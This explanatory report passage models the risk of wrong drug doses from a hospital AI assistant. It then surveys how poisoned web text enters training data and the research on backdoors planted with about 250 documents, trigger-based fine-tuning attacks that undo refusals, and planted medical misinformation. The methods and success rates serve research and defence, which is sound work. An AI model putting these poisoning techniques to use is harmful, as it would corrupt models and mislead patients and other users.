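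The last factor is 0.1, on the assumption that reviewers catch nine in ten of the errors that reach them. If they catch only half, it rises to 0.5 and the total rises fivefold, to 500 harms in a million, even though the web, the search and the model have not changed.

A hospital could easily make this mistake by measuring how often its reviewers catch errors of any kind. Suppose the reviewers see 100 wrong answers. Eighty are absurd, such as a dose in kilograms, and the reviewers catch them all. The other 20 are plausible, and the reviewers catch 10. The hospital reports a 90% detection rate, which implies a miss rate of 0.1. That figure is accurate for errors in general, but a false page with a believable dose produces a plausible error, and the reviewers miss half of those. The right miss rate for the chain is therefore 0.5.

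The earlier factors need the same care. An average web page on kidney medicine may have little chance of coming up in a search, but someone who plants a false page will try to make it easy to find. $R$ therefore has to be estimated for the false pages that actually exist, and it may differ greatly between an accident and an attack.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, use the same product rule for the steps of a cyberattack. They assume every step is necessary, so the attack fails if any step does. This lets them ask experts a fairly simple question: how likely is the attacker to complete this step, given that he has completed the previous one?

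Wrong doses can reach the nurse by other routes as well, such as a misapplied trial or a hallucination. If the routes are independent and have probabilities $P_1,\dots,P_K$, the chance that at least one leads to harm is

$$1-\prod_{k=1}^{K}(1-P_k),$$

which for small probabilities is close to their sum. *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* takes only the most plausible path for each risk. That saves work, but ten unlikely routes can add up to more than one likely one. The hospital's routes are not independent either, because they all end with the same reviewers, and a short-staffed night makes every kind of error more likely to get through. The better method is to work out how often a plausible wrong answer arrives by any route, and then apply the reviewers' miss rate to that.

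### What would prove the model wrong

Whoever builds a threat model should state in advance which observation would count against it. The hospital's model predicts 100 harms from false pages in a million queries. If auditors check 10,000 queries, they should expect to find one harm, but there is a 37% chance they will find none even if the model is right, so they would learn almost nothing. If they check 30,000, they should expect three, and the chance of finding none falls to 5%. If reviewers catch only half of plausible errors, the auditors should expect 15 in those 30,000 queries. The auditors must be able to recognise a wrong dose and trace it to the page it came from, so they need a log of what the search fetched.

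It is easier to test the factors one at a time. The hospital could ask its reviewers to check 20 plausible but wrong doses in an exercise that involves no patients. If they missed 10, the hospital would have strong reason to doubt its assumption that they catch nine in ten, without having to wait for an accident.

### Numbers when data are thin

Hardly anyone has good data for all four factors, and people disagree about whether to estimate numbers without it. The most developed recent attempt to do so is a pair of papers from SaferAI, a research organisation, and its collaborators. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes the general method. It defines risk as how often a chain of events begins, times the probability that it runs to the end, times the harm that follows. Experts give a best guess and a plausible range for each quantity.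 A computer then draws a value from each range, calculates the risk, and repeats this many times to produce a spread of results.

The spread matters because errors in the assumed values multiply. If each of the hospital's four assumed values could be half or double the figure in the table, the estimate of 100 harms in a million could be anywhere from about 6 to 1,600. The extremes are unlikely, since all four values would have to be wrong in the same direction, but a reader given only the 100 would not know they were possible.

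Murray and his co-authors argue for numbers mainly because numerical forecasts are easier to prove wrong. A forecast that damage will rise "significantly" is as hard to refute as the UK government's warnings of what "could" happen. If a model predicts a tenfold rise and none appears, someone has to recheck its assumptions. Numbers also show where experts disagree. Two experts may both call the risk "moderate", even though one doubts that the search would ever fetch a false page and the other doubts that reviewers would miss it. Regulators can also set limits in numbers, as in American aviation, where failures that would prevent a safe landing must occur less than once in a billion flight hours.

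Ziosi and colleagues warn that scores can compress uncertainty and give a false sense of precision. The cyber study partly supports this warning. Its researchers invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each had to make 50 estimates, with ranges and reasons, for a single ransomware scenario. Ideally, experts whose estimates were further from the group's average would give wider ranges. But the correlation between this distance and the width of the range varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another, so some experts' stated uncertainty was almost unrelated to how much they differed from the group. One expert gave a figure three times lower than the baseline they were supposed to start from. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions at this stage.

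The methodology paper describes a more encouraging check. The researchers altered three of twelve probabilities, along with the reasons for them, before sending the set to an expert reviewer, and he objected to all three. However, he was only one reviewer in one field, and spotting an altered number is easier than knowing the true one. The method also leaves out routes to harm that nobody thought of, and it probably underestimates risks in which a few rare disasters cause most of the damage. The researchers have tested it in depth only on cyberattacks and don't claim that it works for problems such as bias. It would need to be tested on hallucinated doses before anyone relied on it for them.

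*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) recommends Bayesian methods, which start with an expert's estimate and revise it as evidence arrives. Suppose an expert thinks that reviewers miss one plausible error in ten, and the hospital gives this estimate the same weight as ten observed cases, one of them a miss. The exercise then adds 20 cases with 10 misses. The revised miss rate is $(1+10)/(10+20)$, or about 0.37, which raises the estimate for the whole chain from 100 harms in a million to about 370. More exercises would soon make the expert's original estimate irrelevant. Such exercises can't establish how often an attacker will choose to plant a false page, so that factor is likely to remain a judgement.

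Murray and Barrett's paper describes a proposal by Wisakanto and colleagues to place likelihoods in broad bands that span orders of magnitude, which avoids implying that anyone can tell a probability of 0.01 from one of 0.012. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts how likely each level of harm was over five years, from negligible to catastrophic. The resulting estimates are still opinion, but asking about each level separately keeps a small chance of catastrophe from being hidden in an average.

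A hospital can also use defences that don't depend on accurate probabilities. *From nuclear safety to LLM security* (2025) collects such strategies from other fields, including designs that fail safely, compartments that stop damage from spreading, and devices that shut a system down quickly. The hospital could stop the assistant from entering prescriptions and have it return no dose when the approved guide doesn't contain one. Both measures would make sense whether the true figure was 6 or 1,600 in a million, although the estimate would still help the hospital decide how much to spend on them.

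## How polluted text gets into training data

The false 500 mg dose can affect the hospital assistant through training only if the page that gives it gets into the training set. Developers discard the great majority of the pages they collect.

### From web page to training set

A crawler is a program that follows links and saves a copy of each page it reaches. AI companies run their own crawlers and don't publish what they collect, so most of what outsiders know about crawled training data comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. It supplies 97% of the documents available for Dolma 3, a recent open training set, and all of the documents in two others, FineWeb and DCLM, according to Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*.

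A page drops out at this stage if its owner blocks crawlers. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than a million customers of Cloudflare, a web security company, had chosen to block AI crawlers by July 2025. It also cites a finding that over 28% of the most actively maintained and important sources in C4, an older training set, closed themselves off completely between 2023 and 2024. Careful publishers are among those who block crawlers, so the text that remains may be worse on average.

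A saved web page contains a lot of layout code and menus, so extraction software keeps only what looks like the main text. *DataComp-LM* (2024) compared two extraction programs with the ready-made text that Common Crawl provides. Models trained on either program's output scored at least 2.5 points higher on the paper's main benchmark than models trained on the ready-made text. The developers of a recent Turkish model, described in *MoganBert-TR* (2026), avoided the ready-made text because it contains leftover menus. Extraction usually leaves in false statements from the body of an article, such as an incorrect dose.

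Developers then filter the pages. A small program guesses the language of each page and drops those in unwanted languages. Fixed rules drop pages that are too short, too repetitive or too full of symbols, or that come from a blocked address. A quality classifier, itself a trained model, scores the remaining pages by how closely they resemble writing that developers want more of, such as Wikipedia articles or educational pages. According to *A Survey of LLM × DATA* (2025), the DCLM pipeline runs this classifier last, when far fewer pages remain, because it needs the most computing power.

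Developers also remove copies, some before filtering and some after. *Dolma* (2024) reports that, for the dataset's first version, developers dropped 53.2% of documents because their web address had already appeared, then 14.9% of the rest because the text was identical or empty. Many pipelines also catch near-copies by comparing short runs of words. Removing copies limits the effect of posting one false page a thousand times. However, *Olmo 3* (2025), which started from 252.6 billion documents, treats a high number of copies as a weak sign of quality. That is probably right for most pages, but it could also favor an error that many sites have copied in good faith.

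None of these steps checks a dose against the drug's label. Zhang and colleagues ran public pipelines on the output of Poison Fountain, a protest service that feeds crawlers text and program code containing deliberate mistakes. Three annotators checked a sample by hand and found defects in 66.5% of the code. StarCoder2, a pipeline for code, let through 93.6% of Poison Fountain's code, compared with 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub. Of the checked code that passed, 65.2% was defective, nearly the same proportion as before filtering.

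The results for text varied more. DCLM's pipeline kept 0.1% of Poison Fountain's text, FineWeb's kept 13.0% and C4's kept 50.8%. Most removals came from one rule requiring most words to contain a letter, which removed genuine technical documentation even more often. When the researchers applied DCLM's quality classifier directly, 42.6% of the poisoned text passed the threshold for keeping a page, compared with 11.2% of real English web pages. Commercial developers may have better filters, but outsiders can't test them.

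### Datasets that could change after collection

Research on data poisoning long assumed that an attacker could get material into a training set. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) found that this was possible because material can change between the time one person selects it and the time another downloads it.

Many image datasets were only lists of web addresses with captions, since storing the pictures would have been expensive and legally awkward. Users downloaded the pictures themselves, often years later, without any check that an address still held the picture the compilers had seen. Web addresses can change owners, and the researchers calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of the images in either of two large datasets. Wikipedia had a related weakness. Its editors usually remove vandalism within minutes,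 but developers train on periodic snapshots, and a snapshot taken before the vandalism is removed preserves it permanently. The researchers estimated that this exposed 6.5% of English articles, though they expected bans and editing limits to keep any real attack well below that.

Carlini and colleagues did not alter any data. They searched two of the image datasets for signs that someone had already exploited the weakness and found none. After they warned the maintainers of ten datasets, six began publishing a cryptographic hash for each image, a short code that is computed from the image file and changes if the file does. Downloaders can then discard any image that doesn't match its hash. The researchers also proposed holding back each Wikipedia snapshot until editors had corrected it. They calculated that waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of vandalism caught from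 50% to 90%.

A strict hash check can discard much of a dataset. When the researchers downloaded an old set of 3.3 million images again, 2.9 million were still online but only 1.1 million matched the originals. The check would reject the other 1.8 million, though presumably most had changed only because someone had resized or re-saved them. Neither hash checks nor editorial review suits Common Crawl, which has no trusted first copy to compare with and no editors to review changes.

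### Reader comments as a route

Graf and colleagues studied this larger and messier source. Many web pages contain text that their owners did not write, such as comments from readers. HalfLife, the researchers' method, estimates how likely a planted comment is to end up in a training set. It multiplies conditional probabilities, like the hospital's chain from false page to harm:

$$P(\text{included})=P(\text{page takes comments})\times P(\text{extracted}\mid\text{posted})\times P(\text{kept}\mid\text{extracted}).$$

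For the first factor, they scanned 181,857 pages from a recent Common Crawl archive and found comment systems on 3.4% of them. For the other two, they worked on saved copies to avoid harming real sites. They replaced existing comments with planted ones averaging 37.5 words and ran the pages through the software used for Dolma 3. Extraction kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of those passed the filters. Multiplying the three rates gives about 0.13%.

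| Stage | Share that passes | Left from 1,000,000 pages tried |
|---|---|---|
| Page takes comments | 3.4% | 34,000 |
| Comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 24,400 |
| Page passes the fixed rules | 28.8% | 7,000 |
| Page passes the English-language filters | 40.4% | 2,800 |
| Page passes the quality classifier | 47.1% | 1,300 |

The filters remove planted comments mostly because they reject the surrounding page. They assess whole documents, and a few dozen words change a page's score very little. About 7.2% of pages with their natural comments passed, not much more than the 5.5% of pages with planted comments. The researchers also had a language model, GPT-4.1, reword the planted comments over several rounds with feedback from the filters, but this did not significantly increase how many survived.

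Graf and colleagues set a target of 250 poisoned documents because another team had planted a backdoor with that many. If 0.13% of attempts succeed, getting 250 comments into the training set would take attempts on about 190,000 pages, of which some 6,500 would have a comment system. The researchers themselves estimate 100,000 to 1 million pages, which they consider within reach of automated posting.

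The true figure for a crude campaign is probably near the upper end or beyond it. In a separate count of pages with comment systems, only 84,429 out of 372,883 let people post without an account. If the 3.4% includes pages that require an account, and the attacker has none, the 190,000 attempts become roughly 820,000. The estimate also doesn't account for comments that spam filters or moderators may delete before a crawler arrives. Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% of Common Crawl would exceed Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3, 0.067% of documents. But an attacker would have to try every page in the crawl to plant comments on that scale.

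Advertisements can place text on other people's pages, but almost none of it reaches training data. An advertising network usually chooses the advert by auction while a visitor's browser is loading the page, and Common Crawl saves pages without running the scripts that start the auction. Among more than a million advertising slots in its archive, 92.9% were empty placeholders and none contained a text advert. When the researchers loaded 10,000 pages in a full browser, most slots filled, but browsers keep such adverts in sealed frames that the surrounding page can't read. Only 5.6% of the slots yielded any text, all of it automatic topic suggestions and stray code that no advertiser had written.

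Some developers also use a language model to rewrite untidy web pages as clean prose. Graf and colleagues tested how this affects four kinds of poison, using about 250 to 310 documents for each. Rewriting removed nearly all the poison that depended on exact characters. Planted gibberish survived in 1.2% of documents, and the trigger phrase of a backdoor meant to produce unsafe answers survived in 6.7%. False claims in ordinary sentences survived in 65.3%, since improving a paragraph's style does not require changing a claim in it, such as a dose.

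### What the planted text did to small models

To find out whether such comments affect a model, Graf and colleagues trained models of five sizes, from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters (weights). The planted text favoured Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, or Pfizer over Moderna. The researchers wrote 60 questions and answers for each pair of companies, used 40 as poison and kept 20 for testing. A model's score is how often it gives a higher probability to the answer favouring the promoted company than to the same answer with the names swapped. Models trained without the poison scored between 51% and 57%.

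After pretraining, the researchers fine-tuned each model on unpoisoned examples of helpful answers (instruction tuning). The table shows the rise in the score, in percentage points, over a clean model of the same size.

| Parameters | 0.001% poison, before tuning | 0.001%, after | 0.1% poison, before tuning | 0.1%, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 | 1.8 | 18.6 | 7.4 |
| 150 million | 4.7 | 3.1 | 20.1 | 5.6 |
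| 260 million | 6.5 | 4.2 | 19.6 | 4.9 |
| 709 million | 11.1 | 1.5 | 20.7 | 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 2.3 | 19.0 | 2.6 |

Before tuning, the larger models were no more resistant than the smaller ones, and at the lowest poison rate they shifted more. Tuning removed most of the effect, and more of it in the larger models. At the 0.1% rate, the smallest model kept about 40% of its shift, while the two largest kept under 15%. With 20 test questions for each pair of companies, a remaining difference of two or three points could be due to chance.

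The trend with size is encouraging, but five small models are weak evidence that it continues in commercial models, which are hundreds of times larger and tuned for much longer.

The poison rates were also higher than an attacker could easily reach. The 1.3-billion-parameter model was trained on about 52 billion tokens, so even a rate of 0.001% means some 520,000 poisoned tokens. If a 37-word comment is about 50 tokens, that is roughly 10,000 comments in the finished training set. With 0.13% of attempts succeeding, an attacker would need around 8 million attempts. The 190,000 attempts would yield 250 documents, which was enough for a backdoor in the earlier experiment but would not produce the shift in brand preference that Graf and colleagues measured.

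### Protest poisoning in 2026

Some people now pollute training data openly, as a protest. Poison Fountain appeared around the start of 2026 with the stated aim to "inflict damage on machine intelligence systems", as Landymore (2026) reported in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*. An anonymous source claimed that its members worked for major American AI companies. Participating website owners direct AI crawlers to the service, which generates a new faulty document for each request. Zhang and colleagues counted 306 posts on its Reddit forum by June, and its developer had written more than half of those with a known author.

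Artists' tools have a larger following. Nightshade alters images in ways that people barely notice but that teach an image generator to associate words with the wrong pictures. People downloaded it 250,000 times within five days of its release in 2024. In its creators' tests, fewer than 100 altered images could corrupt a model's response to a particular prompt. Later research cited by Zhang and colleagues found that such protections weaken when developers adapt their training or enlarge the images first.

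In the most publicised poisoning success of 2026, a Reddit community devoted to poisoning AI, with 46,000 followers, spread the invented story that Donald Trump had died of rabies in June. The search engine DuckDuckGo's AI summary repeated it for a time, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026). DuckDuckGo builds these summaries with models from outside providers such as Google and OpenAI, as Krytyka Polityczna's *To głupsze, niż myślisz. Tak manipuluje się twoim chatbotem* explains. The summary answered a question about current news, so the story probably came from posts the search fetched, not from training data. Help Net Security's *Using Reddit to manipulate AI search results is surprisingly easy* (2026) describes experiments in which about 13 words were enough to do this. Reddit told AdNews that it had not acted against the community because its posts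 were "clearly satire".

No one appears to have shown that protesters have changed a commercial model through its training data. The nearest evidence comes from Zhang and colleagues, who searched public archives and identified eight web addresses that protesters had named as serving polluted text. In the first half of 2026, Common Crawl stored 564 distinct documents from three of these addresses. Only 14 came from Poison Fountain. Most of the others came from Nepenthes, a tool that traps crawlers in an endless maze of machine-generated pages.

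The researchers also searched FineWeb, a finished training set. They found one Nepenthes page in a portion with more than 443 million documents. The page contained nonsense about the Red Sox, the Dutch and the population of Las Vegas, but the language filter had rated it as English with 98.5% confidence. The researchers did not train a model on any of this material. The 564 documents would probably not have a noticeable effect because they have little in common, and a backdoor depends on many documents that repeat the same pattern.

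TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* suggests that specialised systems in hospitals and banks are more exposed to poisoning, because they learn from narrower data with fewer checks. This is plausible, but the article gives no example of such a system being poisoned.

### Provenance records and better filters

A provenance record lists where each document came from, when a crawler fetched it and, ideally, who could write on the page. With this record, a developer who learns that a source is bad can find and remove its pages. Searching for known bad text would not work against Poison Fountain, which never serves a fixed text. Removing duplicates would not help much either, because only 16 of the 525 copies that Common Crawl saved from Poison Fountain and Nepenthes were repeats.

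Protesters often announce their sites, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers use the announcements as a warning. This would have caught all three sources the researchers traced, but missed two sites run by the developer of another crawler trap. No post in their collection had disclosed those two sites, and Common Crawl had stored 4,353 distinct documents from them.

Graf and colleagues propose that extraction software separate comments from the main text, then either drop them or filter them on their own. Developers could also give less weight to pages where anyone can post, and compare successive copies of a page to flag new comments. Dropping every comment would block the route Graf's team studied, but it would also discard a lot of ordinary human conversation, which is much of why AI companies value Reddit. It also wouldn't remove false pages written by their own publishers.

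Knowing where a text came from does not show that it is true. If a typist at a respected hospital enters 500 mg instead of 50 mg, the provenance record will correctly show that the page came from a reputable source and that nobody tampered with it. Carlini and colleagues discuss trusting material only when it appears on many different websites. This would probably catch the typist's error, but it would miss errors that many sites share and discard true information that only one site has published.

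The remaining option is to check the content itself by running the code and verifying the facts, which software would have to do because there are billions of pages. Zhang and colleagues gave six language models the same instructions as their human annotators and asked them to find the defects in Poison Fountain's output. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the annotators scored 0.92 with one another, while the models scored between 0.16 and 0.57 with the annotators.

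## What polluted data does to a model

When polluted text gets past the filters, a few hundred documents that repeat one pattern can plant a backdoor, which does nothing until a chosen phrase appears in the input. Documents that repeat a false claim can lead a model to make that claim to anyone who asks. Larger amounts of junk make a model slightly worse at everything. When models learn mainly from the output of earlier models, each generation can lose some of the variety of the one before.

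Researchers first showed such effects in much simpler programs. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008), in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, made a spam filter useless by controlling only 1% of its training messages. Their messages were full of ordinary words, which the filter then treated as signs of spam. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, attacked support vector machines, which separate two classes of cases by the boundary with the widest margin. Only the cases nearest the boundary fix its position, so a few well-placed false ones can move it. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, planted backdoors in image recognisers that were triggered by a visual pattern. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large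 Language Models*, report that triggers in text models have included particular words, whole sentences and a style of writing.

### A backdoor from 250 documents

Researchers studying poisoned pretraining used to assume that an attacker controls a fixed share of the training data. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, set this share at 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that would be 260 million poisoned tokens. Under this assumption, larger models are safer because they train on more text, so an attacker has to poison more of it.

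Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team came mainly from the UK government's AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained models of four sizes from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per parameter, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the text. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice as much text. They ran each of the 24 combinations three times, producing 72 models.

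Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. A model with the backdoor should write normally until the trigger appears in its prompt and produce gibberish after it. The researchers measured this with perplexity, which is roughly the number of tokens a model is choosing between at each step:

$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p_i\right),$$

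where $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to the $i$-th token. If every token had a probability of 1/20, the perplexity would be 20. Fluent prose has a low perplexity and random tokens have a very high one. The researchers had each model continue 300 test prompts, with and without the trigger, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a working backdoor.

With 250 poisoned documents, the backdoor worked at every model size tested. The rises in this table are approximate, read from charts Anthropic published, and cover the last part of training.

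| Parameters | Training tokens | Share of tokens in the 250 documents | Rise in perplexity after the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 240 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 410–520 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 400–500 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 400–500 |

With 500 documents the results were similar, and they differed even less across the four model sizes. With 100 documents the backdoor never worked. The two largest models began producing gibberish after training on roughly 100 to 125 poisoned documents, so the runs with 100 may have used only slightly too few.

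Using 20 times as much clean text did not dilute the poison, probably because the trigger phrase hardly ever appears in the clean text, so nothing there teaches the model to continue it differently. Souly and colleagues add that larger models learn from fewer examples, which could offset any dilution.

The researchers also tested a trigger that makes a model switch from English to German, in case the gibberish result was a special case. To save money, they resumed the pretraining of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from the halfway point. They varied the poison rate from 0.1% to 5%. Runs with different rates reached about the same success after the same number of poisoned examples. The poison worked less well when many poisoned examples were in one batch, the group of texts that a model processes before each adjustment of its weights. The researchers suspect that a model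 needs a certain number of separate adjustments to learn the behaviour.

The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, with a more dangerous behaviour. Developers fine-tune models partly so that they refuse harmful requests. Souly and colleagues added examples in which a harmful request came with a trigger and the answer complied. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, the attack's success depended mainly on the number of these examples, even when the fine-tuning data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service, behaved similarly. With the German trigger, the attack's success rate on that model passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples at all three dataset sizes. The training settings mattered more than the amount of clean data. A sixteenfold increase in the learning rate, which sets how far each example moves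 the weights, cut the number of poisoned examples needed from 90 to 20.

Further training on clean data weakens a backdoor. In Pythia, the German trigger weakened slowly over at least 1,700 more steps of clean pretraining. The speed depended on how the researchers had mixed in the poisoned data, but they had too few cases to explain the differences. In the Llama experiments, they put all the poisoned data at the start of fine-tuning, and the backdoor's success rate fell to nearly zero after 100,000 clean examples.

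### Objections to the 250-document result

A hospital assistant that produced gibberish after a strange phrase would be a nuisance, but staff would notice at once. A believable wrong dose would be far worse, and these experiments don't show that 250 documents could plant one. Anthropic notes that earlier researchers found it harder to plant backdoors that make a model write insecure code or get around its safety training. The fine-tuning experiments did plant a harmful behaviour, but that attack requires access to the fine-tuning data, which is smaller and more closely held than the public web.

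The study also tested no model larger than 13 billion parameters. The count held steady over a twentyfold range of sizes, which is good evidence that it does not suddenly start to grow just above that range, but the largest commercial models are much larger. No run used more than 40 tokens per parameter, so the study does not cover models trained for much longer than their size requires.

The most serious doubt is whether a backdoor planted in pretraining survives the rest of the training. Souly and colleagues ran a small test, using German questions with English answers as a stand-in for safety training. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 such examples cut the backdoor's success rate to below 30%. In Pythia, the rate fell almost to zero. But this test favours the defender, because the researchers knew the hidden behaviour was a switch to German and trained directly against it. A developer who doesn't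 know about a backdoor has to rely on general safety training, which may not cover it.

Other evidence on survival is mixed. In experiments by Zhang, Rando and colleagues, a gibberish backdoor survived later fine-tuning, while one meant to remove refusals mostly did not. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) found that backdoors in a model from Anthropic's Claude family survived standard safety training and were more persistent in larger models. However, they planted those backdoors by fine-tuning. None of the three studies tested the case that matters most, a harmful backdoor planted during the pretraining of a very large model that then goes through full safety training.

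Souly and colleagues conclude that poisoning gets easier as models grow, because the web offers more places to put a fixed number of documents. This is right about the number of documents needed, but an attacker still has to get them through the crawler and the filters, and few of the planted comments in the HalfLife tests got that far. Anthropic similarly says that access to the training set was always the attacker's main problem, and adds that anyone who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could make that page longer. A longer page may not help as much as this suggests, since the poison worked less well when it was bunched together.

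### A planted false belief

A false belief has no trigger. It can affect every user who asks about the subject, and the output looks like an ordinary answer.

Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, tested this with medical misinformation. They had GPT-3.5 write false articles on topics in general medicine, medications and neurosurgery; 50,000 articles cost less than $100. They then trained seven models with 1.3 billion parameters, each on 31.4 billion tokens from The Pile, a public collection of text that includes a large archive of medical research. One model got only the original text. For the other six, false articles replaced 0.5% or 1% of it. The team also trained models with 4 billion parameters on about 105 billion tokens. To measure the harm, they gave the models short openings, such as the name of a drug followed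 by "risks", and reviewed hundreds of the resulting passages by hand.

In the experiment that attracted the most attention, the researchers used their lowest dose of poison, replacing one million of 100 billion training tokens, or 0.001%, with vaccine misinformation. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* reported that this took about 2,000 articles and increased harmful content by 4.8%. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review of medical uses, reported that the poisoned models still did as well as clean ones on standard tests. The tests included questions from medical licensing exams, so a hospital that chose its assistant by exam score would not have detected the poisoning.

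The 4.8% increase is small, and it came from models that only continue a text. Fine-tuning might remove part of the effect, as it did with the planted brand preferences in Graf and colleagues' experiments. The 0.001% result comes from one dataset size, so it doesn't show whether the number of articles or their share of the text matters.

Teaching a model a false belief probably takes more poisoned documents than planting a backdoor. Suppose that 190 documents in the training text give the right dose of a drug as 50 mg and 10 give it as 500 mg. A model that reproduced these frequencies would give 500 mg a probability of 5%. To make the wrong dose the more likely answer, an attacker would need more than 190 false documents, and the number would grow with the amount of accurate text about the drug. A backdoor's trigger is new, so no accurate text competes with it. Real models don't copy frequencies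 exactly, but the example suggests that obscure subjects are the most vulnerable. If only three documents mention a drug's dose, four false ones outnumber them. Alber and colleagues found that specific drug names were among the rarest medical terms they counted in The Pile, while terms related to depression, strokes and blood pressure were the most common.

Alber and colleagues also built a check on the finished model's output. A language model breaks each passage into simple statements of the form "this drug treats that disease", and software looks for them in a medical knowledge graph, a database of 21,706 concepts and 416,302 relations between them. The check caught 91.9% of harmful passages, but about one in five of the passages it flagged was harmless. Its performance depends on the database. When the researchers substituted a well-known medical vocabulary with few such relations, the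 check recognised only about 11% of true statements. Early versions also had trouble with negation and were likely to match a sentence saying that aspirin does not treat a certain kind of stroke with the opposite statement.

### A general loss of quality

Most pollution has no target at all. It consists of broken pages, machine-made filler and the output of crawler traps. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, measured how such material affects a model on ordinary text. They trained models of 135 million to 1.29 billion parameters with various amounts of random text or French translations mixed in, and compared each with a clean model of the same size at the same point in training. If $\varepsilon$ is the poison rate, the relative rise in perplexity on clean text is

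$$\Delta(\varepsilon)=\frac{\text{perplexity of the poisoned model}}{\text{perplexity of the clean model}}-1\approx C\,\varepsilon^{a}.$$

For small rises, $\Delta$ is almost the same as the increase in loss, the quantity that training is meant to reduce. The constant $C$ sets the scale of the damage, and the exponent $a$ determines how fast the damage falls as the data get cleaner. Cutting the poison to a tenth cuts the damage to a hundredth if $a=2$ and to a tenth if $a=1$. If $a=0.5$, nearly a third of the damage remains, so cleaning the data helps much less.

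A smooth theory predicts $a=2$. To see why, imagine a model with a single weight $\theta$. Clean data pull it towards 0, and poison pulls it towards 1. Training on the mixture minimises

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\theta^2+\varepsilon\,(\theta-1)^2,$$

and the minimum is at $\theta=\varepsilon$. The loss on clean data is $\theta^2$, so it rises from 0 to $\varepsilon^2$. The ground at the bottom of a valley is almost level, and a small step away from the lowest point costs next to nothing. Halder and colleagues prove that the same holds for any number of weights, provided that the loss is smooth and has a proper minimum on the clean data.

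Their measurements did not fit this, because the exponent was not a whole number and changed with the size of the model and the length of training. They attribute this to heavy-tailed data, in which rare, extreme examples carry much of the information. A learner has to limit how much any one example in such data can count. Lowering the limit reduces the influence of each poisoned example but also discards information from genuine rare examples.

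Call the limit $\tau$. The error from lost information shrinks as $\tau^{-\beta}$, where $\beta$ is smaller when the tails are heavier. The error from poison grows as $\varepsilon\tau^{\gamma}$. The two are about equal when $\tau=\varepsilon^{-1/(\beta+\gamma)}$, and both are then of the size $\varepsilon^{\beta/(\beta+\gamma)}$. The loss is the square of this, as in the valley, so

$$a=\frac{2\beta}{\beta+\gamma}.$$

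With $\beta=\gamma=1$, the exponent $a$ is 1. Cleaner data allow a higher limit, but a higher limit lets each remaining poisoned example do more damage, so the total damage falls more slowly than the smooth theory predicts. When the tails are very light, $\beta$ is large and $a$ returns to 2.

Language models have no explicit limit of this kind. Halder and colleagues argue that training time plays the same role, because models learn strong patterns before weak ones, and stopping training leaves the rest unlearned. They found signs of the necessary heavy tails in a model with 168 million parameters, but present the link as a hypothesis. They also warn that the law may not hold at very low poison rates. These small models are not a sound basis for estimating how much polluted data a commercial model can tolerate.

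This law depends on the poison rate, while the rate hardly mattered for the backdoor. The two results are compatible because they measure different things. Halder and colleagues average over clean text, in which the trigger does not appear. If $C$ and $a$ were both 1, a poison rate of 0.00016% would raise perplexity on clean text by 0.00016%, which nobody would notice. Yet that rate was enough to make a model with 13 billion parameters produce gibberish after the trigger. Souly and colleagues found that perplexity in their backdoored models stayed low whenever the trigger was absent.

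The theory also includes something like the fixed count. In Halder's simplified model, poison is diluted when every feature has plenty of clean examples. When a feature has few clean examples, a single poisoned one can ruin what the model learns about it, however much clean text there is about other things. With the same tails as in the example above, the exponent drops from 1 to 0.5. A trigger phrase that appears only in poisoned documents is an extreme case of this scarcity.

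### Model collapse

The web now contains a great deal of text written by language models, and later models train on it. Even if none of that text is false, this training can lead to model collapse, which *Future of AI Models* (2025) defines as the gradual loss of diversity and meaning that follows when output from one generation of models contaminates the next generation's training data.

*RAG Collapse* (2026) uses a die to explain the cause. If a fair die is rolled ten times and then reweighted to match the results, any number that didn't come up can never come up on the new die, or on any die made from its rolls. Ten rolls have a 73% chance of missing at least one number. In text, rare facts, such as the dose of a seldom-used drug, disappear first.

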